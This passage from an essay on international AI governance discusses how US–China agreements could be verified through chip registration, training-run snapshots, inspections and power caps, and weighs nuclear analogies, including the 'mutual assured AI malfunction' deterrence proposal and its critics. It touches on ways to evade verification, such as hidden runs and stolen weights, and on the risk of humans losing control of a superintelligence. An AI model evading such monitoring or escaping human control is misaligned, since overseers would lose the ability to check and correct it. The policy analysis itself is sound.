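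Advanced chips are easier to track than warheads in one respect, because only a handful of companies make them and could register each one at sale. Chips already sold are harder to track. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 to do two of the largest runs in the table at once, if someone gathered them in a few places.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need. Satellite photographs, energy records and informers need little or none, inspections need the other government's permission, and the most precise methods need special features in the chips. This resembles the Cold War sequence from satellites to inspectors, except that the chips would help monitor themselves.

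Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how that might work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips, ask the developer to show which run had produced each snapshot, and repeat parts of the run to check that the results match. If a developer had hidden a large run, it would be unable to account for some snapshots. The method also depends on knowing where the chips are, so that nobody trains on unregistered ones.

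Baker and colleagues go further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), proposing six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips and separate monitoring devices to whistleblower programmes for staff, so that cheating would require defeating several at once. They think states could eventually verify rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips, but warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

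A government that suspects American chips contain back doors will probably not accept monitoring features inside them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. Separate devices that both governments had examined might be easier to accept, but they would still sit in data centres that also serve military or intelligence customers, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verification and secrecy applies with little change.

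Several things would remain very hard to check:

- Whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Much of modern training consists of running a model many times and rewarding its better answers, which looks a good deal like ordinary use.
- Small improvements to an existing model, which need far less computing than training a new one.
- Copies. A finished model is a set of files that a thief could carry out on a drive, while a warhead is a single object.
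- Whether a human really approves an attack. The same drone can wait for permission or not, depending on its software, and an inspector would see only the setting in use that day.

This last difficulty matters because Trump and Xi say they agree on military use. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A human would still be involved, but might decide very little.

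Rules about released models are easier to check, since a government can test its rival's models without permission. British and American institutes have done this with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Chinese officials would find it harder to test American models, because the best ones are closed and their developers restrict access from China. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US–China dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could cover public models fairly well but would miss those that companies use only internally.

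A cap on the electricity a data centre may use would be the closest equivalent to the 1972 launcher freeze, and each side could check the other's compliance with satellites and power records. But if American chips did twice as much work per watt as Chinese ones, equal caps would give the United States twice the computing power, and Beijing would have reason to demand a higher cap. Unlike the launcher freeze, the cap would also limit ordinary commercial services.

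### Is AI enough like nuclear weapons?

The best-known case for learning from nuclear arms control comes from Kissinger, who negotiated much of SALT I, and the political scientist Graham Allison. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an article in Foreign Affairs, they called the United States and China the only two AI superpowers and argued that this gave the two countries a short time to agree on guidelines. They wanted Biden and Xi to discuss AI directly, advised by scientists from both countries. This is essentially the bipolar argument, with a warning that the field may not stay bipolar.

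They also acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. AI is digital, so it spreads more easily than bombs. It is also changing faster, which leaves diplomats less time. They argued that governments had learned useful habits from nuclear diplomacy, not that governments could reuse the old treaties. The talks in Geneva fit that modest claim reasonably well, but they produced no guidelines.

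In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare AI competition to nuclear deterrence rather than arms control. They argue that a state close to building a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. Its rivals would therefore act first. They could spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because every state could expect this, none would make a reckless bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction and argue that it already describes the great powers' position. They would combine this deterrence with keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

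This would explain how rivals might hold back without a treaty. They might still want one, because clear rules about which projects are acceptable would reduce the chance of an attack by mistake. Critics think the threat is less credible than nuclear retaliation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that a state could tell when its rival was about to succeed, or that sabotage would stop the rival for long. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

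Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. Retaliation comes after an attack, so a country whose forces can survive one has no need to hurry. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI project, so it rewards whoever acts early, an incentive Schelling hoped arms control would prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that states could agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities. But states would still have to check what happens inside the data centres.

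Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote in an essay on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than they are, according to VOA. If he is right, the winner of the race could lose control of its system, and a rival's loss of control would be as dangerous as its success. That weakens the relative-gains logic, because neither government would want to build a superintelligence first without a way to control it. But both governments would have to believe Wang's claim, and Trump evidently does not.

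Other critics object to the comparison because AI is useful for almost everything. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained lasting power more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. If that also holds for AI, a few months' lead in the best model matters less than governments think, and a cap on the largest training runs would do the leader little harm. Washington's chip controls suggest that American officials value being first much more highly.
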